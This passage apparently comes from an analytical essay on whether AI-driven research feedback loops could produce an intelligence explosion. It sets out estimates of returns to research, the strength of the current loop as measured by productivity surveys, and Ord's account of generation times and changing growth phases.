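These estimates use the number of human researchers in a field as a measure of effort. Eth and Davidson adjust them twice, both times by judgement. They first raise them to account for improvements that the data miss, such as better ways of using a finished model, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4 for AI software. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments and the AI in their scenario would not.

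An r between 0.5 and 2 means a feedback exponent between 0 and 1.5, a range that includes linear growth, exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Forethought calls an explosion "at least decently likely" under these conditions, but the data are consistent with almost every position in the dispute between Chollet and Yudkowsky.

A system with r below 1 could still improve very quickly for a while. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, but AI software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. However, r has to fall eventually, because there must be some best possible software for any fixed hardware.

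Training time could also slow the loop, since laboratories often train their largest models for months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten each training run. If efficiency rose thirtyfold, for instance, they could train a system ten times as large in a third of the time.

### How strong the loop is now

The Forethought scenario assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop could sustain an acceleration at its present strength. Leaving out feedback through company revenue, their condition is

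(return to research) × (research effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The calculation goes as follows:

- Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency. The return to research is therefore 1.
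- A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index.
- To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1%. One whole point must therefore raise it by about 15%.

The paper compares this threshold with what happened over the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated, in a company survey, that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. The paper concludes that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

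Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only the productivity of people, who account for just part of research effort. The next table repeats the calculation with lower figures. Its last row assumes that people make up a third of research effort, roughly their share of model development costs in one estimate the paper cites.

| Assumed gain over 16 points | Research effort gained per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
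|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff survey) | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 2 times (top of METR's survey of technical workers) | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 1.4 times (bottom of METR's survey) | 2% | 7 times |
| 4 times, but only for people's third of the effort | 3% | 5 times |

The lower rows lead to nearly the same conclusion as the paper by a different method, since they fit Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger. The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below Anthropic's survey figure. It therefore seems more likely than not that the loop is still too weak, but this conclusion rests on poorly measured numbers.

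The other evidence that the loop is getting stronger comes mostly from the companies themselves:

- Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- It also reports that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for its models of 2025.
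- OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months.

These figures mostly measure effort and use. Lines of code resemble the papers and patents that Chollet distrusts, because a company can produce many more of them without making faster progress. Anthropic says it has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, despite the eightfold rise in code. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models gained two years' worth of benchmark progress in one does not necessarily contradict this, since the faster pace may not last.

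An Interconnects essay argues that more code might not make progress much faster, because AI research depends heavily on judgement about data and hunches about what to try. An AI that is good at optimising a narrow score may not be good at either. A commenter replied that forecasts of a rapid explosion already assume AI that beats people at all of AI research, including these parts. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how long AI will take to get from excellent programming to excellent research.

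A self-sustaining acceleration could also occur in some abilities and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues consider it more likely at first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then improve its own algorithms faster and faster while its usefulness in the wider economy grew much more slowly.

### How one process could pass through every shape

Ord describes a plausible intelligence explosion in which the shape of growth changes several times. The key quantity is the generation time, the time it takes to complete one feedback loop. It ranges from seconds for a change in the software around a model, to months for a new training method, to decades for a new way of making chips. He doubts that the fastest loops can produce much progress alone, because they change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

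Suppose, as an illustration, that each round doubles an AI's capability and that a round takes a year while people do all the research. Growth then goes through these phases:

1. With human researchers only, capability doubles every year, which is exponential growth.
2. As AI takes over the research, each round becomes 20% shorter than the last. Growth is now faster than exponential, and capability doubles twelve times in 56 months.
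3. Rounds cannot become shorter than a month. Capability then doubles every month, which is exponential growth again, but twelve times as fast as at the start.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve turns into an S-curve.

The one-month minimum stops infinitely many rounds from fitting into 60 months. Capability doubles about 16 times in that period, a rise of some 65,000-fold. The hardware, the training data or the AI's general design could set the ceiling well before the AI reaches any limit of intelligence itself.

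Someone who measured only one phase of this process would infer the wrong law for the whole. Data from the first phase would support Yudkowsky's exponential, data from the second would suggest a hyperbola, and data from the last would support Chollet's sigmoid. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out growth to infinity unless one already knows the form of the equation. An elasticity above 1 is therefore only limited evidence of an explosion, because the elasticity may change later.

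He therefore suggests regulators might require laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. A shrinking generation time would show that the loop itself was speeding up, which a benchmark score cannot show. But he thinks a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve did not change.
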